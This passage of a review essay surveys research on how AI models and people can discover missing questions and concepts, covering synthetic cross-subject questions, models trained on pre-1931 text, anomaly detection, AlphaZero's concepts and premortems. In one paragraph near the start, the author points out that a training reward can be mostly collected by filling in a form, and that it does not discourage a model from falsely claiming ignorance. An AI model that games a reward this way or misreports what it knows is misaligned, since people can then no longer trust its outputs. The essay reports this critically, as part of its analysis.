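To get questions beyond the model's knowledge, Sahoo chose seven subjects: physics, biology, engineering, computer science, economics, medicine and law. For each of the 21 pairs of subjects, a program drew existing questions from both and prompted Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to combine them into one question that needed concepts from both. This produced 7,347 questions from 7,404 attempts. Sahoo kept only questions that scored above 0.4 for being unknown unknowns, but this threshold removed at most four, because 53 of the 57 lost attempts failed on formatting.

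Sahoo then trained the same model on these questions with the reward

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{retrieval}} + 0.3\,\min\left(1, \frac{n}{3}\right) + 0.2\,r_{\text{format}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of concepts the model lists, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if a program can read the form. The retrieval score measures how well the words in the search query match a list of concepts attached to the question. A form that the program can't read gets no reward.

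On 735 new questions, 99.5% of the forms were readable and nearly all listed at least four concepts, but the average retrieval score was only 0.18. With these weights, the model earned a reward of about 0.58 out of 1, and about 0.49 of that came from filling in the form and listing enough concepts, whatever they were. On 100 questions, training raised the overlap with the reference concepts from 0.0421 to 0.0436. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model could have answered the question, so it doesn't discourage the model from claiming not to know things it does know, such as the boiling point of water.

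A question that a model has just written can't be a missing question for it at that moment, because the model has raised it. The model might still answer it with a confident error, but none of Sahoo's scores measures that. The model also showed little sign of treating these questions differently from others. A classifier sorted questions into three groups (these questions, ordinary exam questions and harder exam questions) by how much the model's answers varied when the question was reworded. It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

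Sahoo's way of making the questions may be more useful than the certificates. A program gave the model two subjects to combine, and the model would probably not have raised most of the resulting questions in a conversation about either one. A program could similarly ask the model for questions linking a new medicine to each of the patient's other medicines, their diet and their job. Many of the questions would be useless, and the program would miss any subject not on its list. Sahoo didn't test whether any of the combined questions would have mattered to anyone.

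### Models trained on dated text

Researchers can be much surer which ideas a model lacks if they train it only on texts from before a certain year, because they know which ideas nobody had yet had by then. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang's article in a Chinese science newspaper, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), describes this proposal and several attempts at something similar.

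Many earlier dated models had a different purpose, which was to ensure that models used for forecasting were not trained on text from the period they forecast. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, lists several families, including Ranke-4B, a 2025 series with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English texts from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured the surprisal of each per byte of text. Surprisal is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives a description. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) found a similar rise after the training cutoff in their own model, TypewriterLM, but not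 in a modern Llama model.

High surprise shows that an event doesn't fit what the model has learned, which is a little like noticing an anomaly. But the model can compute surprise only after somebody supplies a description of the event. Some of the rise in surprise probably comes from unfamiliar words, such as "transistor".

Later information can also leak into the training text, and even one passage about relativity could spoil Hassabis's test. Talkie identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and named laws he had signed. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a journal that the library had catalogued under the year of its first volume. By their looser standard, talkie recognised 0.9% of 1,025 events after its cutoff. The leakage is probably greater, because talkie recognised only 53% of the events from before its cutoff.

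### Reaching later ideas

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. According to Zhang, the model usually failed and mostly imitated the language of old physics books.

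Hla had told the model about the effect and supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, so the test was whether the model could explain an anomaly it had been told about. It did not test the earlier step, in which physicists realised that the effect needed a new explanation.

The failures may also be due more to the models' small size than to the novelty of the ideas. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, answered only 37% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even talkie, which is four times as large, only did about as well on a test of common sense as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. There is far less old text than modern text to train on, though Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens of it.

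Vintage models can learn some unfamiliar ideas from examples. Levine and colleagues showed theirs a few programs in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades after 1930, and asked for new ones. The only correct programs the models wrote were one line long or small changes to the examples. One model changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which turned a program for encoding a cipher into one for decoding it.

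Modern models have read about relativity, but they can be tested instead on papers published after their training data ended. *InquiTree* (2026) did this and found that AI agents did worse on these papers than on those they had probably seen in training. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, gave models a research question and papers from before a cutoff date, then scored their proposals by how well they anticipated later papers. Training raised the scores by up to 10.6%. But the researchers supplied the question, and their scoring gives no credit for a good idea that nobody has published yet.

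Researchers can also have a model investigate an invented world. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Ding and Li found that models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. One possible reason is that published papers leave out most failed experiments and abandoned ideas, so models are trained on few examples of researchers abandoning a hypothesis.

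In another study, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. Someone who didn't know Newton's law could still tell from comparing these laws that the model lacked the concept of a single force.

### Can language models make the leap?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that models fail for a structural reason: they have no physical experience to draw on when inventing a new explanation. Induction finds rules in repeated cases, and deduction works out what follows from rules. Zahavy thinks Einstein's starting assumptions came from neither, because there was too little data to suggest them and no earlier premise that implied them. They required abduction, the invention of a new explanation, which Einstein did by imagining physical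 experiences such as falling in a lift.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, object that Max Planck needed no imagined experience in 1900, when he proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency of the light. In their account, classical physics implied that a hot body radiates infinite energy, and Planck couldn't accept this. They conclude that a system needs a physical penalty for being wrong to force it to give up a rule, and that language models face no such penalty.

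This gets the history wrong. Planck had been defending a different formula, Wien's law, and new measurements of infrared radiation disagreed with it. He found a formula that fitted the measurements and then looked for a physical justification. Physicists began to worry seriously about the infinite prediction only some years later. So Planck's case is better evidence that careful comparison with data can expose a missing concept, and a program can make that kind of comparison.

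A recent result in mathematics also counts against Zahavy's claim. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Mullainathan regarded this as a real conceptual advance because the system introduced new abstractions on a small scale, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. The result is evidence that a model can form new concepts while working on a problem, but it is weaker evidence that models can find important questions nobody has asked, because Erdős had already posed this one.

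*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on Kalai and Vempala's theorem on hallucination. It defines a discovery as a true statement absent from the training text. Under the theorem's original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making one. The paper therefore adds a frontier of conjectures that the text makes plausible but doesn't settle, and proves a limit on the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among them. For example, if one in ten of these conjectures were true and the model couldn't tell which, it would produce nine falsehoods for every discovery.

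### Adding a possibility to the list

A person who discovers a new possibility has to revise their other beliefs. Bayes' theorem provides no rule for this, because it only moves probability between possibilities the person has already considered. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the old possibilities in the same proportion to each other but doesn't determine the probability of the new one. Suppose a doctor gives diagnosis A a probability of 75% and B 25%, then learns of a disease C and gives it 20%. A falls to 60% and B to 20%, so A is still three times as likely as B.

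The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this rule fails when the new possibility affects the evidence for the old ones. Suppose the doctor considers A and B equally likely until the patient develops a rash, which occurs in 90% of patients with A and 10% of those with B. The doctor now thinks A is nine times as likely as B. A colleague then points out that the patient's dressing causes the same rash in half of the patients who wear it. With that dressing, 95% of patients with A and 55% of those with B would have a rash. The doctor should now think A is only 1.7 times as likely as B, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at nine.

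In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a program that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each situation, or state, on a list. When it reaches a state that isn't on the list, it adds the state and starts it at the average value of those it already knows. If the known states are worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, the new one starts at 5.

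They prove a limit on the program's regret, the total reward it loses while learning compared with the best possible choices. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT} + H^4SA + H^2S\sqrt{T}$$

for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and Zhu and colleagues consider the limit comparable to the best ones for programs that know every state from the start. The method they adapted has only the first two terms, however. The third is $\sqrt{HS/A}$ times as large as the first, however long the program learns. With 10 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, it is 32 times as large.

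The proof also assumes that undiscovered states are very unlikely to be worth more than the average known one. If one were worth much more, the program might undervalue it and seldom return to it.

This program can easily detect a missing concept when it reaches a state that is not on its list, because it always receives an exact description of its state. A conversation with a chatbot usually provides no comparable signal, since the patient's other medicine is never mentioned.

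*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses a subtler sign, mixed results from the same action. Its program plays the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that doesn't explain the rules or the goals, and records what happens each time it acts on a type of object. If a game involves no chance, the same action in the same situation must always have the same result, so mixed results mean that the program has treated different situations as one. Suppose it pushes 20 blocks and only 10 move, so the entropy of the results is 1 bit. If the blocks that moved were all blue and the others all red, separating them by colour reduces the entropy to zero. The program looks for such distinctions and keeps the ones that reduce the entropy most.

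With this system, Claude Opus 4.8's score for playing as efficiently as people rose from 1.5% to 78.4%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.5% to 84.3%. Removing the part that tracks uncertain results lowered the score by about 20 points. Most of the gain came from other parts, such as the one that writes a working simulation of each game. The 20-point drop overstates the value of looking for missing distinctions, because the part that was removed also directs the program to actions it has rarely tried.

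### Anomalies in physics and astronomy

Real measurements vary by chance, so mixed results alone don't show that a concept is missing. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns: Model Misspecification in Machine Learning for Physics*, call a model misspecified if no choice of its parameters would make it match the process that produced the data. In 1998, two teams set out to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up. No choice of parameters in the model they had been using could produce this acceleration, which physicists now attribute to dark energy.

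The sign of misspecification is a failed prediction, such as events that occur more or less often than predicted. A rare event isn't enough to show misspecification. If a theory predicts two black hole collisions a year and astronomers see two, its prediction was correct.

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a large discrepancy about once in three million tries. A looser standard could have led them to claim the discovery of the pentaquark, a particle reported in 2003 on evidence that chance would produce only about once in several hundred thousand tries. Later experiments failed to find it. A discrepancy can also have a mundane cause other than chance. In 2011 faulty timing equipment made neutrinos seem to travel faster than light, and in 2014 galactic dust produced a signal that looked like that of gravitational waves from the early universe.

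A model can also pass every available test and still be wrong. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues explain that tests can show whether a model reproduces the observations, but not whether it does so by the right mechanism. A theory nobody has thought of might fit the same data. The method also works only where theories make exact predictions. A patient who feels ill after taking two medicines has no exact prediction to compare the symptoms with, and may blame the original illness.

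Astronomers often search for strange objects without predicting precisely what they will find. In *SNAD*, Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) distinguish outliers, which differ statistically from the rest of the data, from anomalies, which are scientifically interesting. They reserve "unknown unknowns" for phenomena that no current theory predicts. Their example is gamma-ray bursts, which American satellites found in the late 1960s while watching for secret nuclear tests.

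In one of the team's studies, 68% of the outliers were artefacts, such as processing errors. The team therefore has experts label outliers as interesting or not, and an algorithm uses the labels to choose which outliers to show them next. In a search for supernovae among about 26.5 million records of changing brightness, the experts inspected 2,100 outliers and found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, 57 of which were new.

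This is good evidence that the method finds rare objects of known types. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues describe only finds of types that astronomers had already observed or predicted, so there is no evidence yet that it finds unknown unknowns. The method could even make unknown unknowns harder to find, because if an expert mistakes the first sign of a new phenomenon for an artefact, the algorithm will learn to show fewer objects like it.

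### Concepts that a model has and people lack

A model's internal activity may contain concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched it for concepts they could teach to human players.

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and found a direction in its internal activity that separated the two.
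2. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that were good examples of this direction. If the weaker version didn't learn to choose better moves in similar positions, they discarded the direction.
3. They kept directions that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activity on its own games than from its activity on games between strong human players. This suggested that human players didn't already use the concept.

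Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. The researchers didn't name or explain the concepts, so the players had to learn them from examples. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so the improvement could partly come from practice or easier puzzles. It is still the most direct evidence that people can learn concepts from a model's internals.

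Chess also makes the task easier, because games have winners and AlphaZero's choices are known to be good. If researchers found an unfamiliar concept in a language model that gives medical advice, they couldn't assume it was useful, because it might be one of the false rules that Dunn and Eida warn about.

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. But a person or another model usually labels each feature after looking at the texts that activate it, and if the feature matches no existing concept, they are likely to label it as the nearest familiar one.

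### Methods for people

The simplest way to find a missing question is to ask someone with different knowledge, such as the pharmacist in the case of the two medicines. In a 2010 paper, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online for anyone to solve, and found that people whose expertise was further from the subject were more likely to win. This is evidence that outsiders contribute ideas that insiders lack, but it doesn't show that outsiders find missing questions, because the companies had already decided what to ask.

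An outsider who notices a missing question also has to raise it. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of groups in which each member had some information that the others lacked. The groups spent much more of their discussion on what everyone already knew than on what only some members knew. Reviewers may be less likely to drop their questions if they write them down before meeting the team. The same may be true of users who ask a second chatbot what is missing before showing it the first one's answer.

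Checklists remind people to ask questions that somebody has already thought of but that are easy to forget. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. But a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario by David Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction. The results may differ because the first study had no comparison hospitals, or because staff use a compulsory checklist less carefully.

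In a premortem, members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. They didn't measure whether the reasons were correct, but the psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem in 2007, cited the experiment as evidence that the technique makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they thought of the problems that would have occurred.

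AI forecasters can run premortems too. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* compares the written reasoning of four forecasting agents on 1,367 questions, such as whether the US Congress would pass a temporary budget. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent ranked ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each piece of reasoning. Three of the features concern what the forecaster might be missing, and the table shows how often each ranked in the top three.

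| Forecaster | Ways the forecast could be wrong | Other perspectives | Unlikely events outside any trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's agent | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

FutureSearch's own agent was also the most accurate of the four. FutureSearch adds up the three columns and says that its agent focused on these features 61% of the time, compared with 7% to 15% for the others. But a single piece of reasoning can have more than one of these features in its top three, so the share of reasoning with at least one could be as low as 38%.

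FutureSearch acknowledges that it doesn't know whether this habit causes the better forecasts. Its agent routinely writes a section on the strongest arguments for each side, which would make these features prominent whether or not they helped. Also, most of the dangers the agent lists are known unknowns. On the budget question, it gave an 84% chance of success and named a shutdown lasting several months as the main way it could be wrong, a risk that anyone following the news might have thought of. A better test would have the same model make each forecast with and without a premortem, and check how often the event that made a forecast wrong was on the premortem's list.
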